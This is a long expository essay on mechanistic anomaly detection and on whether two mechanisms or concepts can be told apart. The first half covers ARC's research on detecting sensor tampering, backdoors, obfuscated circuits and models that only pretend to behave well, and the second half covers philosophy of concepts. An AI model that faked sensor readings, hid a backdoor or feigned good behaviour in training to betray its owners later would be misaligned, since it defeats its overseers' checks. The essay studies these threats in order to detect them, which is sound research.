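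ARC's suggested remedy uses a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When nobody attacks, and when a defence succeeds, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is there. When a robber fakes both readings, the diamond's presence no longer explains why they agree. A detector could therefore check whether the two readings still have the same common cause, regardless of how the diamond was kept safe. ARC has put this undeveloped idea aside until it has a better account of explanations.

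Even a familiar reason can cause a false alarm if it is rare. Suppose the people who assembled the trusted set are confident that tampering accounts for at most 1% of it. Under ARC's cautious version of the plan, any group of reasons that accounts for at least 99% of the set might include all the good ones. A harmless reason behind only 0.5% of the trusted cases could be missing from that group, so the detector has to flag it. ARC regards such errors as manageable, because checking the trusted set more carefully allows a limit below 1%.

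The quirky models show a similar problem in practice. EleutherAI plotted Mistral's activations in a middle layer for the questions about city populations. Normal and anomalous questions separated along the direction of greatest variation, and easy trusted questions separated from hard normal ones along the direction of second-greatest variation. A user who set a threshold from the trusted questions might flag hard questions that the model had answered normally. AUROC does not reveal this, because it compares hard normal questions only with hard anomalous ones. A detector could have a perfect AUROC and still put every hard question above the threshold. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a threshold may be difficult for this reason.

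Functional attribution also responds to unusual inputs. A slightly modified version distinguished familiar kinds of picture from unfamiliar ones with AUROCs of about 0.80 to 0.90 on a standard set of tests. Keenan and colleagues count this as a further use of the method, and for many purposes it is, but it means more false alarms for someone who wants to know only whether the reason has changed.

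One strategy they suggest for choosing a threshold is to accept false alarms on, say, 5% of the trusted examples. If one input in a thousand is anomalous and new harmless inputs resemble the trusted ones, a detector that catches every anomaly will still raise about 50 false alarms for each real one. If the harmless inputs are harder or less familiar than the trusted ones, the number will be higher. Whether that is acceptable depends on the effort needed to check each alarm, which may be small for a photograph of a cow and large for a vault that someone has to open.

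### What the trusted set must already guarantee

All these methods assume that the model produced its trusted outputs for the right reason. Keenan and colleagues state that a user must trust the mechanisms behind the examples as well as the outputs, and that such examples may be hard to obtain. However, their detector needs few of them. With 50 trusted pictures, one version had an AUROC of 0.988 on a standard backdoor. The detector also tolerates some contamination. When 5% of the trusted pictures contained the trigger, that version's AUROC fell to 0.878, from 0.997 with the full trusted set.

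A classifier with a shortcut might use it on every input, including those it classifies correctly. Mallen and colleagues raise the same possibility for language models, which might always use a mechanism that does not track the truth but gives wrong answers only on questions nobody can check. Their experiments do not cover this case, because their models did use the correct rule to answer Alice's questions.

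The cow classifier poses the same problem here as it did for counterfactual simulation. Suppose the trusted set consists of cows on grass and camels on sand, and the classifier has learned to detect grass. Grass is then its normal reason for answering "cow", so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar reasons would not flag the output when the classifier labels a camel on grass "cow".

Mechanistic anomaly detection is more useful if the classifier uses the animal when it is large in the frame and the ground when the animal is small. Suppose a causal test, using directions found in other pictures, has shown that the classifier relies on the animal in close-ups. Those close-ups could serve as the trusted set, and a detector might flag pictures of distant cows that the classifier had labelled correctly because of the grass. The detector would also have to avoid flagging pictures just because the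 cows are small in the frame.

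## Could two mechanisms differ and yet be impossible to tell apart in practice?

A detector of unfamiliar mechanisms may fail because nobody has built the right one yet. ARC's plan for the diamond in the vault assumes that one can be built, meaning that if a model can reach the same output by two clearly different mechanisms, some efficient method can determine which of them was at work on a given input. Christiano examined this assumption in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (2022) and guessed there was about a 20% chance that some formal version of it is both true and strong enough to rule out tampering with the cameras.

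He had some evidence for the assumption. It would be odd for hidden structure in a computation to affect the output without leaving any detectable sign, and he knew of no function with two clearly distinct mechanisms and no known way to tell them apart. But the assumption covers every possible computation, including those of number theory and physics, and a claim that broad is more likely to be false than true. The lack of a known counterexample is also weak evidence as long as nobody can define "distinct mechanisms". And some calculations respond to a structure without displaying it. For example, a determinant, a single number computed from a table, can show that a group of workers can all be matched to suitable jobs without showing who gets which job.

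### Two reasons for passing the Fermat test

The hardest case Christiano found is a test for prime numbers. To apply the Fermat test to a number n, one picks a random smaller number a, computes aⁿ, and divides by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. With a = 2, the number 7 passes, because 2⁷ = 128 = 18 × 7 + 2. The number 15 fails, because 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves a remainder of 8.

The test is efficient, meaning roughly that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of digits. Repeated squaring reaches high powers quickly, so testing a 300-digit number takes at most about 2,000 multiplications. Trying every possible factor up to the square root would take around 10¹⁵⁰ divisions.

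Every prime passes for every a, and most other numbers fail after one or two tries. The exceptions are the Carmichael numbers, which are not prime but also pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17.

Primes and Carmichael numbers both have no repeated prime factor, and p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime factor p of such a number n. A prime meets this condition trivially, since its only prime factor is itself. The number 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, and it meets the condition because 2, 10 and 16 all divide 560. By Fermat's little theorem, a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by a prime p that does not divide a. So if a has no factor in common with 561, a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, by 11 and by 17, and therefore also by 561, which passes the test as a prime would.

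Such exceptions are rare among random numbers, but a search can select for them. There is no prime between 558 and 562, so someone who looks for one there and accepts any number that always passes the Fermat test will get 561. Christiano's worry about the vault is similar. If protecting the diamond becomes harder than faking the picture, a search for plans that lead to a good picture will tend to find plans that fake it.

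### A stronger test, and why the weak one does not supply it

The Rabin-Miller test separates the two cases by also checking smaller powers. If a⁵⁶⁰ leaves 1, then a²⁸⁰ must leave a square root of 1, meaning a number whose square leaves 1. When the modulus is a prime p, the only square roots of 1 are 1 and −1 (the same as p − 1), because x² − 1 = (x − 1)(x + 1) and a prime that divides a product must divide one of its factors.

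| Power of 2 | Remainder after division by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |

Since 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, 67 is a square root of 1 modulo 561. If 561 were prime, the only square roots of 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 is not prime. The calculation also gives its factors, because 67 − 1 = 66 is a multiple of 33, 67 + 1 = 68 is a multiple of 17, and 33 × 17 = 561. Some values of a don't show that a composite number is composite, so users repeat the test with several.

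Because this test exists, Carmichael numbers are not a counterexample to ARC's assumption. They illustrate a different danger, that a training process might find the weak test but never the strong one. The two tests look alike, but Christiano sees no obvious way to convert one into the other automatically. The strong test relies on a fact about square roots that the weak one doesn't use. It is also more complicated, so learning it could be much harder. Mathematicians knew the Fermat test long before they found a reliable efficient test in the 1970s.

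Christiano hoped to describe the strong test as a small edit to the weak one, for instance by marking parts of it to be randomised. If the edit took fewer parameters to describe than the weak test itself, then a search that could find the weak test should also find the edit. The best candidate was another strong test, a randomised version of AKS, which replaces the number a with a + X, where X is an algebraic symbol. When n is prime, (a + X)ⁿ and a + Xⁿ are equal modulo n. With n = 3, expanding the cube gives the extra terms 3a²X and 3aX², which vanish modulo 3 because they are multiples of 3. Christiano thought such an edit plausible but did not have one. He said that finding one would make him meaningfully more optimistic about the whole conjecture.

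### What follows if no efficient method exists

If there were no stronger test, a mathematician could understand every step of the Fermat test, and know exactly why primes and Carmichael numbers pass, without being able to tell why a particular 300-digit number had passed. Christiano draws the same conclusion about neural networks. Interpretability can help when there is an efficient way to tell two mechanisms apart but nobody knows how to train a model to use it, though understanding the model does not provide such a method if none exists.

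More or better labels would not help either. In ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, Christiano separates two conjectures. The first is that researchers can efficiently find explanations specific enough to distinguish good actions from tampering. The second is that they can efficiently find a discriminator, a procedure that sorts the two correctly whether or not it explains anything. If the second conjecture failed, the problem would be deeper, because training could not produce the discriminator even with perfect labels for every training case.

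Christiano considers three ways to protect the vault in that event:

- **Make tampering harder than the real task.** Developers could install many redundant sensors and use other AI systems to look for weaknesses in them. However, this depends on what a model takes a "sensor reading" to be. If it is whatever ends up in a file in a data centre, an intruder who controls the data centre can erase all the evidence. Safety would also rest on a balance of physical power between the defenders and more capable systems selected for tampering.
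- **Make accidental tampering impossible.** A plan that defeated the sensors would then have to aim at doing so, and the system that proposed it might be easier to examine than the one that predicts its results. But if a predictor can foresee success without distinguishing the two mechanisms, a proposer may be able to plan for success without distinguishing them either.
- **Rely on the model's knowledge.** It would be strange for a model to understand faces or diamonds only as well as the Fermat test captures primes. Researchers could try to define what it means for a model to know that it is tampering, detect the tampering it knows about, and check that its knowledge is good enough. Nobody has a definition of "knowledge" precise enough for this.

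### Explanations as heuristic arguments

A definition of "explanation" would make all of this easier to study. ARC's candidate is the heuristic argument, which estimates a quantity by treating events as independent until someone points out a connection between them. In Filan (2023), an AXRP interview, Mark Xu of ARC discusses the hope that a formal theory of such arguments would allow a mathematical definition of a mechanistic anomaly.

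Suppose a model causes a disaster only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the model's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of disaster is about 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million trials, whereas waiting for a disaster would take about 10¹⁸. The estimate has to change if someone then discovers that the conditions have a common cause, but no later discovery can invalidate a proof. Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), compares the estimator ARC wants with a program that checks proofs. The estimator would take a circuit and arguments about how it works, much as a proof checker takes a statement and its proof.

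In a detector, such an argument would be the explanation that ARC's plan requires. In a short talk, *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman (2023) explains that the argument would identify features of the model's activations that account for its success on trusted data. The detector would then check whether the same features predict the model's success on a new input. A feature might be as simple as the product of three activations.

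### What a saboteur can hide

ARC proved that someone can deliberately hide a mechanism, given certain cryptographic assumptions. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker chooses a classifier f and a source of inputs. One input is then picked at random as the trigger, and the attacker builds a second classifier that disagrees with f on the trigger and on at most a small fraction ε of inputs overall. The defender receives either f with a random input or the second classifier with the trigger. Given a full description of the classifier, the defender must decide which pair it is.

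A defender with unlimited computing time can usually win if ε is small enough. The defender learns from examples how the classifier normally behaves, predicts its answer on the given input, and compares the prediction with the actual answer. Let d be the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers of this type can label in every possible way (the VC dimension). The defender's lowest achievable probability of error is proportional to d × ε, up to the one half that guessing gives. With d = 100 and ε = 0.000001, it is some constant times one in 10,000.

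With limited computing time, the answer depends on the type of classifier. If an efficient algorithm can learn every classifier of a given type from examples, an efficient defence also exists. For decision trees of moderate size and uniformly random inputs, the defence takes no longer than running the tree once. But no efficient defence works for all circuits of moderate size, because the attacker can obfuscate the circuit, which means rewriting it so that reading its code reveals nothing useful beyond its inputs and outputs.

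This theorem concerns what a defender can work out from the finished classifier. An efficient discriminator exists, because the attacker could detect the trigger by comparing each input with it. As with the Fermat test, the difficulty is finding the discriminator, and here the proof shows that finding it can be impossible for someone who starts from the finished classifier.

### The no-coincidence principle

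ARC has also tried to state precisely why it expects explanations to exist. In ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), Neyman starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 3 made up 11% of the digits of π instead of 10%, Gowers would expect someone to be able to explain why.

Neyman's version concerns reversible circuits, which turn strings of 3n zeros and ones into strings of the same length, with no two inputs giving the same output. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. If n = 10, then 2²⁰ inputs (about a million) end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output ending in ten zeros, so about 1,024 of them should do so. The probability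 that none would is roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴.

Some circuits have the property for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every digit turns a string ending in ten zeros into one ending in ten ones. The conjecture is that there is always some reason, and that an efficient program can check it. The program would receive a circuit and a short piece of advice. For every circuit with the property, some advice must make the program accept, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice may make it accept. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, a widely doubted claim about which statements have short proofs.

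Sampling must not be enough to determine whether the property holds. In an earlier attempt, the coincidence was a circuit that outputs 1 on every input, but a program could check that fairly well by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation of the circuit's behavior.

*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* (2025) proves that, given a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies much stronger versions. Neyman thinks that the conjecture itself, if true, probably cannot be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics.

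Neural networks need not behave like random circuits. In many networks with random weights, the outputs for different inputs become more alike with each layer. Testing a million inputs may then reveal little more than testing one, so it is no great coincidence if none of them produces a particular kind of output. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) shows that in very wide networks with suitably scaled random weights, the outputs for different inputs become nearly independent exactly when the function each unit applies is non-linear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs. The common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, fails this condition but meets it if 1/√(2π), about 0.4, is subtracted from its output. As a first step towards extending the conjecture to neural networks, Dunbar and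 Aaronson propose networks that meet the condition as a new setting, where the coincidence would be that no input in a given set makes all the outputs negative.

The conjecture concerns whether explanations exist, so even if it is true, researchers might not be able to find them and tell mechanisms apart. For 561, the explanation is the list of its factors, 3, 11 and 17. Anyone who has the list can quickly check that 2, 10 and 16 divide 560, but the Fermat test alone does not provide the list.

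### Objections and changes of plan

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, criticised the programme in a series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025). One objection is that some facts about a model have no deeper explanation. For example, a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because that is how people write. If an explanation may take such regularities for granted, it needs a rule against also assuming that the model always behaves well when asked, because that would also be true of a model that is only pretending to behave well.

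Another objection is that the system guarding the diamond might hire people or build another AI to help. The explanation for its success may then be that its helpers pursue the goal it gave them, which fits whether they protect the diamond or fake the picture. Matolcsi also doubts that anyone can usefully define what counts as "the usual reason". A narrow definition will constantly set off alarms over harmless novelties. If the definition is broad, a system that behaved well in training only because this helped it gain power could later betray its owners for the same "usual reason".

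Jacob Hilton of ARC replied that false alarms and unexplained regularities were among the objections that concerned him most. He thought a theory of heuristic arguments that worked for neural networks would be valuable even without anomaly detection.

Christiano returned to the discussion in 2026 and described two ideas that ARC had dropped. ARC had expected to treat some logical facts as inexplicable, such as the value of a queen in chess, but now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone. Only facts about the data, such as which names people write together, may go unexplained, and ARC prefers simple ones. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it should not be left unexplained. ARC has also stopped trying to divide a limited amount of explanation among the behaviours that matter most, and now looks for one explanation of the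 whole model. Christiano agreed with Matolcsi that ARC's methods cannot guarantee that the systems an AI builds will behave well.

These changes followed from a new goal, which Neyman set out in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025). Given an explanation of a network's structure, an estimator should predict the network's average output at least as accurately as running it on random inputs for the same amount of time. The estimator may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tried, out of 2ⁿ possible ones, and a simple argument suggests an average of 0. The estimator must then output 100/2ⁿ until someone supplies a structural reason for a higher figure. ARC has methods that meet this goal for several kinds of random problem, including simple random networks. For trained networks, Neyman reported substantial but incomplete progress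 on a two-layer case in which only the second layer was trained.

Anomaly detection is now an optional part of ARC's plan and "mostly on the back burner", according to Mike Winer's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). Winer writes that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that he could not begin to explain how it would work, although many of his colleagues remain optimistic. In the worst case, obfuscation could defeat any analysis of finished weights, so ARC plans to record structure as training creates it. Neyman hopes that finding an explanation this way would take no longer than training, which would roughly double the total compute.

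In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano, who became ARC's executive director that year, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding these explanations is not much harder than finding the phenomena, to which he gives less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete at about 10%. The 20% figure from 2022 concerned a different claim, so the 10% does not update it. ARC has not recently spent much time on whether an output has the right cause, because Christiano expects that finding explanations at all will be the main difficulty.

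### Do ordinary classifiers contain such cases?

None of these results shows that an ordinarily trained classifier contains two mechanisms that nobody can tell apart. The theorem about backdoors requires an attacker who deliberately obfuscates the circuit, and training on labelled photographs has no such step. The no-coincidence conjecture concerns circuits and networks chosen at random. Dunbar and Aaronson argue that if it is false, inscrutable circuits can be common and people should expect to find them inside AI models. Their concern is reasonable, but training selects networks very differently from random choice.

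Nobody has proved that ordinary classifiers are free of such cases either. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for every type of classifier that an efficient algorithm can learn, and for some others, such as decision trees with uniformly random inputs. These guarantees do not cover large neural networks as a class, even though training regularly finds good ones, because such networks can represent any circuit of moderate size, including the obfuscated ones.

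The failures of existing detectors are weak evidence of a fundamental limit on telling mechanisms apart. On one of Johnston and colleagues' tasks, a distance-based detector did little better than chance, while one based on the effects of attention heads did well. Someone who had tried only the first might have concluded that the two mechanisms were indistinguishable. The many algorithms that fit one small XOR network are not evidence of such a limit either, because researchers had already found those descriptions and the difficulty was choosing between them.

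For the cow classifier, the known obstacle to telling the two mechanisms apart is a lack of pictures in which the animal and the ground vary separately, not a lack of computing time.

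## If two classifiers agree on every possible input, can their concepts still differ?

Running a classifier on every possible picture, including cows on sand, would show whether it followed "cow" or "grass". But another classifier might give exactly the same outputs by a different mechanism, just as the Clock and Pizza formulas give the same sums. No picture could then reveal a difference between the two classifiers' concepts. Whether the concepts could still differ depends on what a concept is, which philosophers were debating long before these networks existed.

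### Agreement by accident and by necessity

The extension of a term is the set of things it is true of. Quine (1951) pointed out in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may have the same extension, since animals that have one organ have the other. The terms still differ in meaning, because one concerns an organ that pumps blood and the other an organ that filters it.

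The terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" agree only about actual animals, and only by what Quine calls accidental matters of fact. If a surgeon removes both of a patient's kidneys, the patient has a heart and no kidney. A heart detector and a kidney detector might therefore agree on every animal in a zoo, but they would disagree on some possible input. Their agreement, like that between "cow" and "grass", covers only the available inputs.

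Each side of a closed polygon ends at a corner where the next side begins, so the polygon has as many corners as sides. A program that tests for "three-sided" by counting straight edges would therefore accept exactly the same closed polygons as one that tests for "three-angled" by counting changes of direction. The programs would disagree about the letter Z, which has three sides and two corners but is not a closed polygon. Whether they agree on every possible input thus depends on which inputs someone has decided to allow.

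One common theory identifies a term's meaning with what it picks out in every possible case. On that theory, "three-sided" and "three-cornered" mean the same when applied to closed polygons. Many philosophers find this too coarse. A child may know that a figure has three sides without having noticed that it has three corners, and inferring one fact from the other takes a short argument.

Quine would have doubted that this question has a clear factual answer. He considers the proposal that two terms mean the same if swapping one for the other never makes a true sentence false. In a language that only describes how things are, "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" pass this test despite differing in meaning, so the test is too weak. Adding the word "necessarily" to the language lets the test distinguish them, because "necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart" is true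 and "necessarily, every creature with a heart has a kidney" is false. But understanding "necessarily" in this sense requires already knowing which statements are true by virtue of their meaning, which the test was supposed to help explain. Quine concludes that, for most purposes, agreement in extension is the closest thing to sameness of meaning that anyone needs to care about.

### Kripke's deviant rule

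Saul Kripke raised a more radical doubt in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), where he presented it as an argument he had found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. It concerns a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Jackman notes in *Answering Kripke's Skeptic* that for each of us there must be some number larger than any we have added. All her past answers fit both addition and quus, a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Asked for 68 + 57, she says 125. A sceptic replies that she has always meant quus by "plus", so she ought to have said 5.

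Two rules fit her past sums equally well, just as two rules fit the cow classifier's training pictures. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic asks whether any fact makes it true that she meant addition, not how anyone could find out which rule she followed. His opponent may cite any fact about her behaviour or her mind, but that fact must also explain why she ought to answer 125, not merely why she does.

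Her disposition to answer is an obvious candidate for what determines her meaning. On this view, she meant addition if she would have said 125 whenever someone asked, and quus if she would have said 5. This is like settling what the cow classifier computes by considering what it would do with a cow on sand.

Kripke objects that a person's dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too long for her to hear or write down in a lifetime. A function that equals the sum for all numbers short enough for her to add, and equals 5 for the rest, matches everything she is disposed to say but isn't addition.

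Kripke argues that we can't extend her dispositions by imagining her with a much longer life and a much larger brain, because nobody knows what such a person would say. She might go mad, or start following a rule like quus. One could stipulate that she would succeed in carrying out her intentions, but that assumes she already intends to add, which the sceptic disputes.

Kripke also objects that people make systematic mistakes. Suppose someone answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would naturally say that this person is trying to add and getting it wrong. But if dispositions determine meaning, the answers are all correct, because the person means whatever function produces them. He regards this as part of the main difficulty, which is that a disposition describes what someone will do, not what they should do.

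The objection about finitude has less force against an image classifier. There are 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades per pixel. That number is finite, and the classifier can process any of these pictures, so its dispositions determine a complete function from pictures to labels. The objection about error still applies in full. If the classifier outputs 0 for a picture of a cow on sand, it may be wrong about cows or right about grass, and a complete list of its outputs does not show which.

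Another reply is that addition is a simpler hypothesis than quus. Kripke answers that simplicity can help someone choose between hypotheses about a fact, but it cannot create the fact. Likewise, the simplest account of a network may be a good guide to how the network will behave, but whether simplicity also determines which concept the network has is a separate question.

### Does the machinery settle it?

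A person who adds by carrying digits uses a method that works for numbers of any length, so perhaps a fact about inner workings could settle what dispositions could not. Kripke discussed this in lectures in 1984, and *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets out his argument from a transcript. He argues against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role in a system, much as a program step is defined by what it does rather than by the hardware that runs it.

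Any physical machine has limited memory. A machine with a fixed memory can still add two numbers of any length if it receives their digits in order, starting with the units, because it only has to remember whether to carry a one. It can't multiply numbers of every length in this way, because the amount it has to remember grows with the length of the numbers. If the brain is such a machine, no program in it gives the right product in every case.

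An idealised machine with unlimited memory can multiply any two numbers, but every physical version eventually breaks down. Burgess gives the example of "nultiplication", which gives the product of numbers below N and zero for all others, where N is greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. A real calculator's outputs will never show whether it computes multiplication or nultiplication.

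Whether the calculator has malfunctioned depends on what it is supposed to do, and physics does not determine that. If it outputs zero for two huge numbers, it has malfunctioned as a multiplier but worked correctly as a nultiplier. This is Kripke's response to the claim that the calculator would multiply larger numbers too if it didn't malfunction, and Burgess calls it the most crucial point in the discussion. Berger (2012) likewise holds that people can know a machine has malfunctioned only if they assume which function it computes.

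The designer's intentions supply the standard for an ordinary calculator. Kripke asks his audience to consider a machine that fell from the sky and has no known designer, and he thinks the brain is in the same position. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* contends that his criticisms fail against the usual definition of physical computation, and that this definition is not circular.

A trained classifier is only partly designed. The developers who labelled the pictures had "cow" in mind, but nobody wrote the rule that the network follows. If the network responds to grass, it is a faulty cow classifier by the developers' standard, but a perfectly working grass detector if its own mechanism sets the standard. Both descriptions are consistent with every possible measurement of its activations.

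Internal evidence can still rule out many candidate concepts. A calculator built in the ordinary way to compute quus would need some part that compares its inputs with 57, and an engineer could check whether a given calculator has such a part. That check is useful even given Kripke's argument, because the engineer would learn how the calculator produces its answers and could predict many of them. But the engineer would need a further reason to call some of those answers errors.

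### Two grammars for the same sentences

The closest philosophical precedent for the problem of two classifiers is a dispute about grammar. In the 1960s, the linguist Noam Chomsky claimed that every speaker knows the grammar of their language, although few could state it (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Knowledge of Language*). Linguists can sometimes write two different grammars that permit exactly the same sentences. If a speaker can state neither, it is unclear what it would mean for the speaker to know one and not the other.

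Quine raised this question about grammars in 1970. He distinguished behaviour that fits a rule from behaviour that a rule guides. A falling stone fits the law of gravity, while a student who consults a textbook before writing each sentence is guided by the textbook's rules. Chomsky needed an intermediate case, where a rule guides speakers who are unaware of it. Two equivalent grammars fit everything a speaker says equally well, so Quine asked Chomsky's followers to explain what would show that one grammar, rather than the other, guides the speaker.

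Gareth Evans answered in 1981 with a miniature language, which Wright describes and criticises in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (1986). The language has ten names and ten predicates, and each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. If "a" stands for John and "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" means that John is bald.

One theory of this language has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. Another has 21 axioms. Ten define what the names stand for, ten define what the predicates are true of, and one makes a sentence true if its predicate is true of the thing named. The two theories assign the same meaning to every sentence in the language, so they agree on every possible input.

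Evans proposed that the theories describe different causal structures in the speaker. Tacitly knowing the first theory means having 100 separate states, each responsible for understanding one sentence, while tacitly knowing the second means having 20 states, one for each word. The speaker uses two of these 20 states to understand any sentence, and each state contributes to understanding ten sentences.

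The difference shows up when people learn or lose a language. Suppose a learner hears all ten sentences that contain "a" and the nine others that contain "F". These 19 sentences include every word.

| | 100 separate axioms | 21 axioms that combine |
|---|---|---|
| States in the speaker | 100 | 20 |
| Sentences understood after the learner has mastered those 19 | 19 | 100 |
| Sentences lost if one state fails | 1 | 10 |

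Someone with 20 states who forgets what "a" means no longer understands any sentence about John, but someone with 100 states could forget that "Fa" means John is bald and still understand that John is happy. In 1987, Martin Davies defended a more general form of this idea, that wherever a theory uses one axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, the speaker's understanding of those sentences should have a common cause.

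Evans did not think these states were beliefs. A man who believes a substance is poisonous may avoid it, keep it from his family, or take tiny doses to build up resistance, depending on what else he wants and believes. A rat that once got sick after eating the substance can only avoid it. The state behind a speaker's grasp of "a" is like the rat's because it is used only to work out what sentences mean. Evans's evidence therefore supports the claim that a system has parts with certain roles, but we would need a further argument to show that it believes anything.

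Wright accepts that patterns of learning and loss would be highly significant, but doubts that they favour the theory with 21 axioms. A supporter of the 100 axioms can explain the patterns by adding that one physical state helps to cause the understanding of all ten sentences containing "a", which is a claim about causes, not about meaning. Wright also notes that Evans speaks of only 20 states for his 21 axioms, because he gives the rule for combining words no state of its own. If speakers did have such a state, damage to it would stop them understanding all 100 sentences, so the same kind of evidence could also decide whether they have one.

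Researchers can collect such evidence far more easily from a neural network than from a person, because they can ablate units to study loss and train the network further to study learning. Suppose two classifiers agree on every input, but ablating a few units makes one fail on all polygons with a short side and the other fail on polygons with a sharp corner. Their mechanisms clearly differ, which meets Quine's demand for evidence beyond fit. Wright's objection is harder to meet, because the evidence concerns how the classifiers produce their outputs, and someone must still argue that this is part of their concepts.

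### Levels of description and a giant table

The vision scientist David Marr argued in 1982 that we can describe an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers which function the system computes and why that function suits its task. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs and the steps it uses to turn one into the other. The hardware level covers what physically carries out those steps. A cash register and a schoolchild may compute the same sums, perhaps by different steps and certainly with different hardware.

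Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes Marr's remark that several algorithms can often carry out the same process even when the representation is fixed. These algorithms may differ in efficiency or fault tolerance. Two classifiers that agree on every input are therefore the same at the computational level but may differ at the algorithmic level. Marr's scheme does not determine whether a concept belongs to the computational level alone or to both, but it explains why two people can each be sure of different answers, because one is thinking of the function and the other of the steps.

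In 1981, Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. He imagined a machine that holds conversations by typing. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation that could take place within, say, an hour. After each message, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins in the same way as the current one and types the next line. It would reply as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, and that all the intelligence it displayed belonged to its programmers.

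Nobody could build this machine. Even if conversations were only 1,000 characters long and used 100 different characters, there would be 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, strings to examine, and the visible universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block replied that his claim concerned what intelligence is, so the machine only has to be conceivable. That answers people who define intelligence as a capacity for certain behaviour. It is weaker against people who claim only that, in the real world, behaviour of this quality is always good evidence of intelligence.

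A similar table could sort polygons by listing every possible image with the label "three-sided" or "not three-sided". Many people would say the table lacks the concept of being three-sided, since no part of it has anything to do with sides. If so, two classifiers can agree on every input while only one has a concept at all. But this does not show that a program that counts sides and one that counts corners have different concepts, because both respond to the structure of the figure.

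Yetman uses representation to explain what a table lacks. On his account, an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it makes the system behave reliably in relation to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. A map of Toronto represents the streets to somebody who navigates by it. The map also carries information about the inks available at the printer's, but it does not represent them, because they have no bearing on what the traveller does. Yetman still counts the map as a representation when the traveller holds it upside down and reliably gets lost.

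When two classifiers agree on every input, they are equally reliable, so only the requirements about use and causal role can distinguish them. The causal tests described earlier are meant to check those requirements. Yetman offers the four conditions as sufficient for representation and leaves open whether they are necessary.

### The case for classification alone

Some philosophers hold that a concept is only a pattern of classification. On this view, having the concept "triangle" means being able to tell triangles from other things, and any two people who classify every possible case the same way have the same concept.

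This view fits what people use concepts for. If two people would agree about whether any possible figure is a triangle, neither could ever correct or misunderstand the other's use of "triangle". The view also explains how people can share a concept such as "cow" even though they learn the word from different examples and their brains differ in detail. Similarly, the networks that He and colleagues trained to track odd and even needed different numbers of units to carry the answer. If every such difference made a concept different, the networks would have several concepts of "odd", and people might hardly ever share a concept.

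It is also unclear which differences in mechanism should count. The Clock and Pizza networks use different procedures when described in terms of angles and midpoints, but the same procedure when described more abstractly. Anyone who distinguishes concepts by mechanism has to choose a level of description and defend that choice, which isn't necessary when distinguishing them by classification alone.

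A defender can also explain the child who notices a triangle's sides but not its corners. This child will hesitate when asked how many corners the figure has, while a child who notices the corners will answer at once. Their difference in behavior went unnoticed only because the original test allowed a single question. In response to Block's machine, a defender can agree that intelligence depends on process but deny that a concept's identity does.

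The most serious difficulty is explaining error. A short-sighted farmer who takes distant horses for cows has the ordinary concept of a cow and applies it badly. If the concept were the farmer's whole pattern of classification, it would include distant horses and the farmer would never be wrong. Defenders can appeal to how the farmer would classify animals in good conditions, but they then have to say which conditions are good without assuming that the concept is "cow". Kripke attributes another solution to Wittgenstein. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, people may say that somebody means green by "green" if, in enough cases, they observe that the person's use agrees with their own. This allows for mistakes, but it makes correctness depend on a community and gives inner mechanisms no role.

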